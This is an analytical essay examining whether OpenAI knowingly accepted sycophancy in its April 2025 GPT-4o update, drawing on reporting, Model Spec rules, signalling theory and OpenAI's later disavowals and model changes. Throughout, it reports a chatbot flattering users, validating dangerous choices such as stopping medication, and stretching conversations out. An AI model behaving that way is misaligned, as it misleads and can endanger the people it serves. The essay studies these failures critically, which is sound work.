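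The difference affects what we can say OpenAI knew. If OpenAI's own account is complete, the people who approved the launch knew that experts disliked something about the model but not what it was. If the reporting is right, at least one team had identified the problem. That team's job was to judge how ChatGPT spoke to people, so its knowledge counts for more than a stray remark by an engineer elsewhere in the company. It would count for more still if someone who approved the launch was in the channel or heard from its members what they had found, but neither account establishes whether that happened.

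OpenAI says that it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly describe the decision as a victory for performance metrics over vibes. In both accounts, OpenAI heard a warning from its own experts and gave more weight to users' reactions.

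OpenAI also says it didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Altman did post on the day of the release that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", but a short post is compatible with expecting a small change. If OpenAI did expect a subtle change, that is some evidence that the people who approved the launch didn't foresee anything like the flattery that followed.

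### General risk and known fault

OpenAI clearly knew that sycophancy was a risk, since it says that staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". That is more specific than knowing about published research. But knowing about a risk isn't the same as accepting every result. Any developer that trains on human feedback has had reason to expect some sycophancy since at least 2023. If expecting some sycophancy meant accepting any amount of it, the term "accepted" would apply equally to careful and reckless developers. General knowledge of a risk mainly shows what a developer should have checked.

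Knowing that HH itself was sycophantic would be much stronger evidence, because someone who sees a fault in a finished model and releases it expects users to encounter that fault. The only evidence of such knowledge in either account is the testers' impressions, which can show only that the developer accepted the faults they had noticed. If the reporting about the Slack channel is right, the team knew that the model gushed over people and tried to prolong conversations. After the launch, users reported much worse behavior. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking the truth. Neither account suggests that a tester had seen anything like this.

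A model that praises everything will sooner or later praise a dangerous decision, so testers had good reason to check how it responded to some. That isn't evidence that anyone did, or that they had drawn the inference. OpenAI says that at the time it wasn't focusing much on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, although the emails in March should have made that use hard to overlook.

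### Choosing not to look

A developer can also avoid learning about a fault by not testing for it. This is usually called wilful blindness when the developer suspects the fault, could easily check for it, and doesn't because it would rather not find out. A missing test isn't enough to show wilful blindness. A company that never thought of sycophancy would be ignorant but not wilfully blind, and the same might be true of a company that meant to test for it but was slow.

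OpenAI had reason to suspect a problem and could have tested for it. Georgetown Law points to two public collections of sycophancy tests, one from Anthropic and one that Sharma and colleagues released with their paper. But there is no evidence that OpenAI avoided testing because it feared the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests was under way but needed to go faster, and OpenAI says that its research on mirroring and emotional reliance hadn't yet become part of the launch process. Both accounts suggest that testing was a low priority more than that OpenAI deliberately avoided it.

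There is still an argument for treating not testing as acceptance. If only developers who run a test can be said to have accepted its result, a developer with something to hide is safest running no tests. A company that measured a 25-point rise in flattery and launched anyway would look worse than one that suspected the same rise and chose not to measure it, although their users would be treated the same.

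Another is that declining a cheap check can reveal how much someone cares about what it might find. Let $p$ be the probability, in the staff's own estimation, that the model is badly sycophantic, $H$ the harm of releasing it if it is, and $C$ the cost of a check that would catch the problem. A developer acting on these estimates will check whenever $pH>C$, so skipping the check implies

$$H\le \frac{C}{p}.$$

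Skipping the check would reveal more about the staff's priorities if they thought at the time that serious sycophancy was likely. Suppose the check would delay the launch by one day. If the staff put the chance of serious sycophancy at one in five, skipping the check would show that they considered releasing a badly sycophantic model no worse than a five-day delay. If they put the chance at one in a thousand, it would show only that they considered the release no worse than a thousand-day delay, which is consistent with caring a great deal about sycophancy. A Slack channel about sycophancy would matter partly because people seldom set one up for a problem they consider very unlikely.

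The calculation also depends on staff having considered the check, and the best counterargument is that they may not have. Developers can't test for every fault, and OpenAI's staff had positive results from offline tests and users, so they may have sincerely concluded that nothing serious was wrong. That would be a mistake, perhaps a blameworthy one, rather than acceptance.

Testing for sycophancy might not have helped either. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated ratings, standard sycophancy tests mostly missed the harm. But this excuses OpenAI less than it would a developer whose model misbehaves only with a few vulnerable users. HH flattered people so widely that ordinary users complained almost at once, and asking it for its opinion of some bad business ideas would probably have exposed the problem.

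The strength of these arguments changes as the launch approaches. For most of the preceding year, OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test looks like carelessness. The company knew of the risk, had public tests available and had its own rule against sycophancy, but it gave the work too little priority. Neither account shows that it deliberately kept itself ignorant. Once testers had objected to this model, OpenAI had a specific reason to investigate and could ask them where to start. It describes its choice as either launching the update or withholding it, but it could also have waited a few days to find out what the testers were reacting to. Neither account says whether anyone proposed this.

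OpenAI launched without finding out, which can reasonably count as accepting the kind of problem the testers had described. In OpenAI's account, the problem was an unspecified fault of tone. If the reporting is right, it was excessive validation, and OpenAI accepted some flattery in that it knew about it and went ahead. Under either account, that acceptance does not extend to the model encouraging people to stop their medication. On the present evidence, OpenAI did not foresee that result, though it had less excuse than most companies because it had received the emails of March 2025.

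OpenAI's internal records could change this verdict. Georgetown Law asks who authorised the release and what internal messages show the company knew about sycophancy. Attorneys general from 42 states demanded records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Messages from the Slack channel would be especially useful if they showed when the discussion began and who read it. If someone who approved the launch had written that users were coming back because HH flattered them, and had chosen HH for that reason, we would have to conclude that OpenAI intended the flattery.

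## Missions and behaviour specifications as evidence

Internal messages like these seldom become public, but anyone can read a developer's mission statement and the rules it publishes for its models. A company accused of building a model that flatters users will cite these documents as proof of what it wanted, but a company that cared only about return visits would probably publish much the same thing.

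### When words count as evidence

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and doesn't bind the speaker. In "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the amount a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

Their standard example can be adapted to a developer that deserves some amount of trust $m$ between 0 and 1. The developer knows $m$, but the public doesn't and thinks every value equally likely. The public wants to give the developer exactly the trust it deserves, while the developer wants slightly more, $m+b$. It can't credibly announce an exact figure, because it would gain by exaggerating and everyone knows that. It may still be able to tell the public honestly whether $m$ is "low" or "high". If the dividing line is $a$, the public responds to each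 word with the average for that range, which is $a/2$ for "low" and $(1+a)/2$ for "high". A developer exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two, so the trust it wants lies halfway between them:

$$a+b=\frac12\left(\frac a2+\frac{1+a}2\right),\quad\text{so}\quad a=\frac12-2b.$$

If $b$ is 0.1, the line falls at 0.3. Developers below it admit that they deserve little trust, and all the others use the same favourable word, whether they deserve a trust level of 0.35 or 0.95. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, the line is at zero, so every developer sends the same message and the public learns nothing from it.

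Statements tell us more when they are expensive for the wrong sort of speaker. Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) showed that a degree can reveal a worker's ability even if the course taught nothing, provided that less able workers find it costlier to get one. Suppose a developer gains $V$ if people believe it puts users first. Keeping a certain promise costs $c_u$ for a developer that really does put users first and $c_r$ for one that mainly wants return visits. The promise distinguishes them if

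$$c_u<V<c_r,$$

because then only the developer that puts users first will find the promise worth making and keeping. A promise never to choose between models by their return rates might meet this condition. A promise to care about users wouldn't, since it costs both developers nothing.

Both results are instances of a general rule about evidence. A statement multiplies the odds that a developer puts users first by

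$$\frac{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{puts users first})}{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{wants return visits})}.$$

A statement is evidence of an aim to the extent that a developer with other aims would not have made it. In an invented example, if 98% of developers with a noble aim and 95% of those with other aims would publish a noble mission, publishing one multiplies the odds that a developer has the noble aim by only 1.03. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second would let a sycophancy test block a release, adopting such a test multiplies those odds by six.

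### From missions to contracts

Of a developer's statements of intent, its mission usually constrains it least. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and wrote that its pursuit of advertising "is always in support of that mission". Its argument that advertising pays for wider access is coherent. But OpenAI could have cited the same mission for keeping ChatGPT free of advertising, by arguing that humanity benefits from advice that no advertiser helps to fund. Because the mission supports either decision, it can't show which aims led OpenAI to test advertising.

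A behaviour specification rules out more conduct than a mission statement does, because it describes particular responses as right or wrong. But the developer can rewrite it, and may face nothing worse than embarrassment for breaking it. OpenAI warns in its Model Spec that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules, so a single bad response doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere about them.

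A test that can block a release constrains a developer more, because failing it delays or cancels a launch. How much more depends on the pass mark and on whether managers can waive the test. A contractual or legal commitment is stronger still, because someone outside the company can enforce it after it becomes inconvenient.

Even an enforceable promise binds a company only to its wording. OpenAI pledges never to sell users' data to advertisers, but it could keep that pledge while using the current conversation to choose which advertisement to show, as it said it would. The ranking also measures only how much a statement constrains a developer, not whether it is sincere, and the people who wrote OpenAI's mission may have meant all of it.

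### What OpenAI's rules asked for

OpenAI's Model Spec of 11 April 2025 was in force when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update. Under "Don't be sycophantic", OpenAI wrote that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", and that the facts in an answer shouldn't change because of how a user phrases a question. When users ask for a critique, the model should be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user shares a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and a warm response that never mentions the syllables counts as a violation.

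The same document contained a guideline headed "Be engaging". In casual conversation, the model was to show curiosity, ask follow-up questions and avoid "trying to wrap things up". If a user mentioned plans to watch a film that night, it should ask whether they had picked one. Telling them to have fun was a violation, because it signalled that the conversation was over. But when users wanted help with a task, the model was to be direct and ask only necessary questions. When they said goodbye, it was to say goodbye too, and asking whether they needed anything else was a violation.

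As written, the rule against sycophancy outranks the guideline. Users and developers can override the rule only with an explicit instruction, while a hint from the context is enough to override a guideline. In training, the balance between the two depends on the undisclosed reward weights.

These rules divide the complaints that ChatGPT's tone team reportedly made about the update. Over-the-top validation broke a written rule. Eagerness to keep conversations going was an exaggerated version of something OpenAI had asked for, at least in casual chat. OpenAI could therefore cite its rules to show that it didn't want the gushing praise, but they give it much less help with the reluctance to let a conversation end. (Politeness may explain the guideline as well as commerce does, since a friend who keeps closing the conversation is poor company.)

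OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 keeps the wording of the rule against sycophancy, so the incident evidently didn't persuade OpenAI that the rule itself was at fault. "Be engaging", though, seems to have disappeared as a heading. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) uses a simplified list of the rules from September 2025, in which "Be warm" comes just before the two rules that used to follow "Be engaging". Some of the old advice may survive under the new heading.

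The October version also contains two relevant rules at the highest level, which neither users nor developers can override. One forbids any relationship with users that undermines their "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The other, "No other objectives", forbids the model to pursue revenue or sell upgrades for OpenAI. In the example, a free-plan user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should explain that the free plan may be enough.

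The "No other objectives" rule governs what the model pursues but leaves open what the company pursues in training it. A developer could reward whatever brings users back and end up with a model that does not pursue revenue but behaves in ways that produce it. OpenAI has partly closed this gap. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rule as a commitment about the company's own intentions, which are to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

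### Wording that fits either aim

The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. Its other statements about usage are similarly vague. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company describes its aim as "healthy engagement". The phrase doesn't define unhealthy engagement, so both a developer that wanted as much engagement as possible and one that worried about overuse could use it.

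In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI said it cares more about whether users do what they came to do than about "time spent or clicks". It also pays attention to whether they return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

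These statements are compatible because time spent and return visits are different quantities and can move separately. In the trial by the chatbot company Chai, the reward that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. A developer that cared only about retention could therefore give up time spent and lose little. Likewise, the break reminders that OpenAI introduced with the August post signal a real sacrifice only if the company wants long sessions, rather than people returning the next day.

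OpenAI's wording on time spent has also changed. In August 2025 it said that it cared *more* about something else, which allows for caring about time as well. In January 2026, as it prepared to sell advertising, it wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." By March the commitment covered only non-beneficial time. The March version allows OpenAI to optimise for hours that it considers beneficial, which the January version ruled out. The qualification may be innocent, because long sessions can benefit users, as when someone spends three hours learning algebra.

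Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses the same problem. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a person because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. Anthropic also says that it doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, though it considers that success important to its mission. It concedes that a wiser civilisation would develop AI under less commercial pressure. That concession is more informative than the mission, since a company eager to reassure people would be tempted to leave it out, but it doesn't show what Anthropic does under that pressure.

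The comparison with a trusted person at least distinguishes good reasons for returning from bad ones. A retention figure doesn't record reasons, so it counts a user who returns compulsively the same as one who returns for good advice. Checking Anthropic's or OpenAI's claim would require another method, such as asking users a month later whether they are glad of the time they spent.

One way to deal with elastic wording is to ask what observation would count as a breach, and who could make it.

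| Statement | What would breach it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| The aim is "healthy engagement" | Nothing definite, until the company defines unhealthy use | Nobody |
| People return because ChatGPT is useful | Return visits rise while users get less of what they came for | Mostly OpenAI |
| OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent | Time spent serves as a reward, a reason to release a model or a target for staff | OpenAI's staff, or anyone with its records |
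| Advertisements don't influence answers | Answers favour advertisers' products more than they would without advertising | Outsiders, in part |
| The facts shouldn't change with the phrasing | The model changes a factual answer when users state their own opinion | Anyone |

The promise about advertisements is harder to test than it looks. An outsider could put the same questions to accounts with and without advertisements and compare the answers. If one model serves both, the comparison would detect influence on individual answers but miss any introduced in training, which would affect both accounts. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly asks how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue to put accuracy before profit, when its workings are far more intricate than those of a social media feed.

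Of the five rules, the one on sycophancy leaves the least room for interpretation and is the easiest to test. Anyone can ask a factual question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion attached, and see whether the answer changes. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025.

### Comparing statements with targets

A developer's internal targets can show what a vague phrase means in practice. In October 2025, two months after OpenAI said that its goal wasn't to hold people's attention, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the announcement, Turley said the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end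 of the year.

This doesn't contradict the August post. Daily users are total users multiplied by the share who use the product on a given day. If that share is 40%, a company can raise daily users by 5% by finding 5% more users or raising the share to 42%. The first is ordinary growth, and a more useful product might achieve both. OpenAI had also said openly that it tracked whether users returned daily.

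But the memo does change how one should read the August post. In the post, OpenAI treated users coming back as evidence that ChatGPT was useful, whereas the memo made daily use a goal with a deadline. If fewer users come back, a team that treats this as evidence will want to know why, and may conclude that the safer model is doing its job and some people need it less. A team has less reason to accept that explanation when it has a target to meet by December. The memo is also better evidence than the post of what OpenAI wanted, because managers wrote it to direct their staff and had little to gain by overstating how much growth they wanted. It doesn't show that they were willing to bring back flattery to get that growth.

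Chai's researchers said they wanted engagement and compared their reward models by retention, so the company's stated aim matches what it measured. The statement would be good evidence even without the figures, because few developers with a different aim would have made it. Denying an interest in engagement is better publicity than admitting it, so a developer's admission is generally more credible than its denial.

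Advertising gives OpenAI a stronger financial reason to break its promise about time spent on ChatGPT. A subscriber pays the same however often they use ChatGPT, but every extra conversation is another chance to show an advertisement. If OpenAI keeps the promise while selling advertising, that will be better evidence of its aims than making the promise was.

Some people inside OpenAI doubted that it would stick to its approach. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of advertisements. In an essay for *The New York Times*, Hitzig wrote that she didn't think advertising was bad in itself but had "deep reservations about OpenAI's strategy". She gave up her job over the issue, so there is little doubt that she was sincere.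 Her resignation shows much less about what OpenAI's managers intended, because she was predicting how incentives would affect them.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that good behaviour may not settle such worries, because a developer that corrects a model's responses can still have a conflict of interest. The developer continues to profit from engagement and to control the features that affect users, so it makes every later decision under the same conflict. On this view, a model that followed the sycophancy rule perfectly would show that the rule had worked so far, but not what would happen when following it became expensive.

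### Whether the rules guide anything

The best reason to take specifications seriously is that developers use them. OpenAI says that it trains its models towards the Model Spec and evaluates them against it. In *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, an Interconnects newsletter post about the first public version, Lambert guessed that the training team already had a similar document and had probably used it when collecting human feedback. If so, the rules were used in training before they had any value as publicity. Lambert's textbook describes specifications as one of the few tools for comparing a model's behaviour with what its designers intended. OpenAI similarly says that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

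Critics can reply that the target didn't affect the decision to release the model in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts found the lack of a sycophancy test astounding. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had already announced, in February 2025, early results on how well the company's models followed the rules across a broad range of scenarios. If those scenarios covered flattery, a new model evidently didn't have to match those results before release.

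Training may also have weakened the rule. OpenAI was using users' thumbs-up ratings to teach the model this rule, but where users rewarded flattery, those ratings would have trained the model to break it.

Since then OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the rules as possible with a few examples each. It says it also runs more targeted tests for sycophancy. This makes it easier to check whether models follow the rules. But OpenAI presents the published scenarios as a way to track gaps between its rules and its models' behaviour, and doesn't say that a poor score would stop a launch.

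A developer can also close a gap between a specification and a model by changing the specification. OpenAI says that when training teaches something inconsistent with the rules, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Model Spec. Changing the rules is sometimes right, since a rule can be mistaken, but it leaves the model unchanged. Anyone using the Model Spec as a baseline should therefore use the version in force when the model was released, which OpenAI makes fairly easy by publishing dated versions. OpenAI also says that it usually writes the rules to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a small shortfall in a new area may be only a delay. The rule against sycophancy, however, had been public since February 2025, so sycophancy was no longer a new area that April.

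The critics are right about the release, but they would be wrong to conclude that the rule meant nothing. OpenAI says that dozens of its staff have contributed text to the Model Spec and that people from many departments approve changes, so the rule is good evidence that OpenAI officially did not want flattery. It is poor evidence of how much the company would give up to avoid flattery, because writing the rule required almost no sacrifice. The update was the first known case where following the rule would have meant holding back a model that users liked, and OpenAI released it.

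## What a disavowal after an incident proves

OpenAI released the flattering update on 25 April 2025. By 2 May it had withdrawn the update and published two explanations, both describing at least part of the behaviour as unintended. A developer that never wanted its chatbot to flatter people would say this, but so would one that had wanted flattery, because once the public was laughing at the result, admitting the intent would drive away customers and help anyone who sued.

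A developer's refusal to disavow flattery after an outcry would be stronger evidence of its intent than a disavowal. Suppose 95% of developers that wanted their models to flatter users would disavow the flattery, as would 99% of those that didn't. A disavowal then barely changes the odds that a developer wanted flattery, while a refusal multiplies them by five.

The details of a disavowal can be stronger evidence of intent than the denial itself. OpenAI wrote that it had no release test for sycophancy, and the employees who ran its tests could have contradicted this if it were false. A developer's later actions can be stronger evidence still, if they require a sacrifice that a developer with other aims wouldn't make.

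### What OpenAI said

The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

| | 29 April | 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI called unintended | Side effects of trying to be useful and supportive | Validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions |
| What it admitted choosing | To adjust the model's personality, with too much focus on short-term feedback | To add a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and to launch despite testers' unease |
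| What it blamed | Neglect of how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time | Several changes that together weakened the primary reward |
| What it promised | More weight on long-term satisfaction, more testing by users, a choice of personalities | Tests for sycophancy, and blocked launches when a model behaves badly |

In the second post, OpenAI wrote that the model had aimed to please users through flattery and also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and so on, "in ways that were not intended". That phrase could apply to the whole list or only to the items after flattery. The first reading is more natural because OpenAI noted in the same post that its Model Spec discourages sycophancy.

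Even on the wider reading, "not intended" denies only that OpenAI aimed for the flattery. To deny that it accepted the flattery, OpenAI has to rely on another sentence in the same post, "We didn't catch this before launch", but the reported Slack channel about sycophancy casts doubt on that claim.

OpenAI first blamed its own emphasis on short-term feedback, then in the later post blamed an interaction between several changes. The later account is kinder to OpenAI, because a company chooses what to emphasize but may not foresee how changes will interact. It also came after more investigation, so the change in explanation isn't necessarily suspicious.

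According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users were more likely to return daily to the updated version, but neither post mentions this. OpenAI listed usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but said of this update only that users seemed to like it.

OpenAI's explanation also covered only one update, and *The Wall Street Journal* has reported a longer history. In an article that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, people who worked on GPT-4o say OpenAI trained early versions heavily on users' choices between pairs of responses. These versions were hardly better at science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, where visitors vote between two models. Engineers kept relying on users' choices in later updates, although some staff had warned overusing them could make the model unsafe. The thumbs-up reward may still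 have been new in April, since ratings and choices between responses are different data. But a reader of the second post could easily conclude that heavy training on users' approval began with that update.

Some of OpenAI's promises would be harder to keep than others. A company could keep the promise about "long-term user satisfaction" by training its chatbot to bring people back if it measured satisfaction by retention, which Meta's engineers named as one measure of it. The promise to block launches is more demanding because it applies even when A/B tests look good, which is when OpenAI failed to block one in April. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up ratings or say how much they would count.

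### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI may have wanted flattery to bring users back, tolerated it for the sake of other things, or been willing to give something up to get rid of it. Its conduct over the following ten months helps distinguish these possibilities.

The withdrawal is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't want a flattering chatbot, because even a developer that wanted one would have withdrawn a version that flattered users this obviously. OpenAI gave up a version that had done well in its live tests, but by then people were baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers and posting them online.

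OpenAI's choice of a replacement is more informative. Fortune quotes a post in which Altman called the chatbot's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" and blamed the last couple of updates. Those included the late March version, known inside the company as GG, as well as the April one. OpenAI went back to GG anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's posts called the restored version "more balanced", which was true compared with the April version, but Altman had already judged GG too sycophantic by a stricter standard. The model remained sycophantic after the rollback, according to a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

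This suggests that OpenAI tolerated flattery. It would not have needed the reason about coding if it had wanted flattery, and it could have rolled back further if it had been determined to remove it, though the model would have been less capable. OpenAI may have meant GG as a stopgap, since Altman promised fixes within the week. That excuse weakens with time, because GPT-4o remained the default until August and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no further change to its personality in those months, though they may omit small ones.

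According to Low's copy of the *Journal* article, OpenAI also declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring and put more resources into understanding it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had trained the new model to avoid flattery, and that overly flattering responses had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in the company's tests.

GPT-5 is the best evidence that OpenAI was willing to give something up. OpenAI had found in its own A/B tests that a flattering version brought people back more often, so it had reason to expect that a less flattering one would reduce usage somewhat. It may not have expected to lose much, though, and a sacrifice shows how much a developer cares only if the developer foresaw the loss. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity could also explain why OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less, since by August the press was reporting on users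 with delusions. OpenAI may have removed GPT-4o at the same time just to simplify its product, because it presented GPT-5 as a single system that would replace a confusing range of models.

Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. The restoration again points to tolerance, this time for the sake of unhappy customers. But there is a decent case for bringing the model back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that these subscribers needed time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. People can value warmth without wanting flattery, and losing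 a chatbot overnight may hurt someone who is attached to it. Restricting the model to subscribers protected revenue, but it also kept GPT-4o away from most users.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would now say "good question" or "great start" more often, and that OpenAI's tests found no increase in flattery. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objects that OpenAI didn't explain how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. One could check by giving the model good and bad questions. If it says "good question" equally often in response to both, even this small praise is flattery.

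OpenAI's October "Code Orange", which set a target of 5% more daily users, confirms that the company wanted return visits. It gives little evidence about whether the company wanted flattery, because staff could try to meet the target by making the model more useful, friendlier or more flattering. Earlier that month, OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, so it was pursuing safety and growth together.

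By the end of October, OpenAI had measured how much worse GPT-4o was than the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians found that GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o when users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 52% fewer when they talked about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

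In a livestream that month, according to To Vima's reprint, Altman described GPT-4o as "a model that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want" and promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. OpenAI had reduced the danger by sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. Still, the livestream is the clearest evidence of acceptance in this history, because Altman both acknowledged the harm and defended keeping the model.

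OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Some business customers kept it until 3 April inside custom versions of the chatbot, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. In its announcement, OpenAI cited better personalities in newer models and low demand, with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the demand, because it includes free users, who couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice.

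People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because it found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. Companies don't usually keep their more creditable reasons private, so OpenAI's silence about this one makes it more believable. But OpenAI retired the model late, when it had little to lose, so the retirement doesn't show that the company would have made the same choice while GPT-4o was its most popular product.

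A small update in March 2026 may be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities. According to its release notes, OpenAI cut back on teasers in GPT-5.3 Instant's responses, such as "You'll never believe…". Teasers encourage users to send another message, so cutting back on them may reduce usage. But if users found the teasers irritating, OpenAI gave up no usage by making the change.

### A new baseline

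OpenAI's disavowal is weak evidence about April 2025. It matters much more for judging what the company did next, because a developer that calls a behaviour a fault gives everyone a baseline for its later models. The developer has also shown that it knows about the behaviour, so if it then keeps the behaviour, it can't say that it didn't foresee it.

This doesn't make every later instance of flattery OpenAI's choice. A developer accepts a behaviour it has disavowed only if it knows the behaviour is still there and has had a reasonable chance to remove it. Altman's remark shows that OpenAI knew GG still flattered users. Keeping GG in use for a few days while engineers worked on a fix would be no more than the emergency required, but keeping it for several months is hard to describe as anything other than accepting the remaining flattery.

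In May, OpenAI knew that GG flattered people too much, so keeping it meant accepting that flattery. By October, Altman knew that GPT-4o was harming some people, so keeping it also meant accepting some of that harm. This later knowledge doesn't show what OpenAI knew or accepted when it decided to launch the April update.

Accepting a harm can also be justified. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and thousands of other users said it had helped them. Even if OpenAI was right to keep the model for these people, it still accepted the harm to others.

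The disavowal sets a baseline for judging OpenAI's later conduct, but only on the matters it covers. OpenAI disavowed sycophancy, but it never disavowed wanting users to like ChatGPT or to come back. The October target for daily users was therefore consistent with its posts, but releasing a sycophantic model to meet that target would have contradicted them.

### Whether to hold repairs against a developer

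Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar problem in American courts. When someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, nobody may use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. For example, if a shopkeeper mends a staircase after a customer falls on it, the customer's lawyer can't use the repair to prove that the stairs were dangerous and the shopkeeper careless. A court may still admit the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it.

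The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first is that repairs are poor evidence of fault, since careful people make them too. The committee quoted an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second reason, to which the committee gave more weight, is that people may hesitate to make things safer if their repairs will be used against them.

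Both reasons apply to AI developers. Training GPT-5 against flattery doesn't show that OpenAI had wanted flattery in April, and a judge who treated it as evidence against OpenAI would give the next developer a reason to leave a fault unfixed. Worry that a fix would be used against it in court might explain why OpenAI didn't mention safety when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, since a California judge was consolidating 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT at about the same time.

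Some courts have doubted that the rule is needed to encourage repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court declined to apply the state's version of it to strict liability claims over defective products. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer wouldn't leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, merely because a repair could be used as evidence against it. That argument applies even more strongly to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI would surely have withdrawn the April update whatever the rules of evidence.

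Someone judging a developer outside court should adopt Rule 407's main idea, that a repair is not an admission of fault, but still consider repairs as evidence. How much a repair cost, how long it took and what the developer left unrepaired all bear on what the developer wanted. Rule 407 itself allows some of this evidence, because it covers only measures taken after the injury. If someone sued over harm that the restored GPT-4o caused in September 2025, the rule wouldn't exclude the April rollback, which could help show that OpenAI already knew about the model's sycophancy.

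The rule also protects measures but not statements. Several federal courts have held that it doesn't cover a company's investigation of an accident, so a court might admit OpenAI's account of what went wrong even if it excluded the new tests. Publishing such an account can therefore be riskier than saying nothing. People assessing developers can reduce that risk by using an admission such as "the wrong call" to understand the decision, without treating OpenAI as worse than a company that made the same decision and published nothing.

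### Keeping the gains

Believing disavowals too readily creates the opposite problem. If a developer can disavow a behaviour without consequence and be believed, it can keep whatever the behaviour earned and call the harm an accident. Suppose an update is worth 10 to a developer and has a one in five chance of causing an outcry. If the outcry would cost 80, the expected loss is 16 and the developer should hold the update back. If a convincing disavowal would reduce that cost to 20, the expected loss is only 4 and the developer can expect to profit from releasing the update.

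No evidence shows that OpenAI made this calculation, but it kept much of the benefit of training on users' preferences even after withdrawing the April version. Staff credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to To Vima's reprint, and OpenAI kept the model on sale after disavowing its sycophancy.

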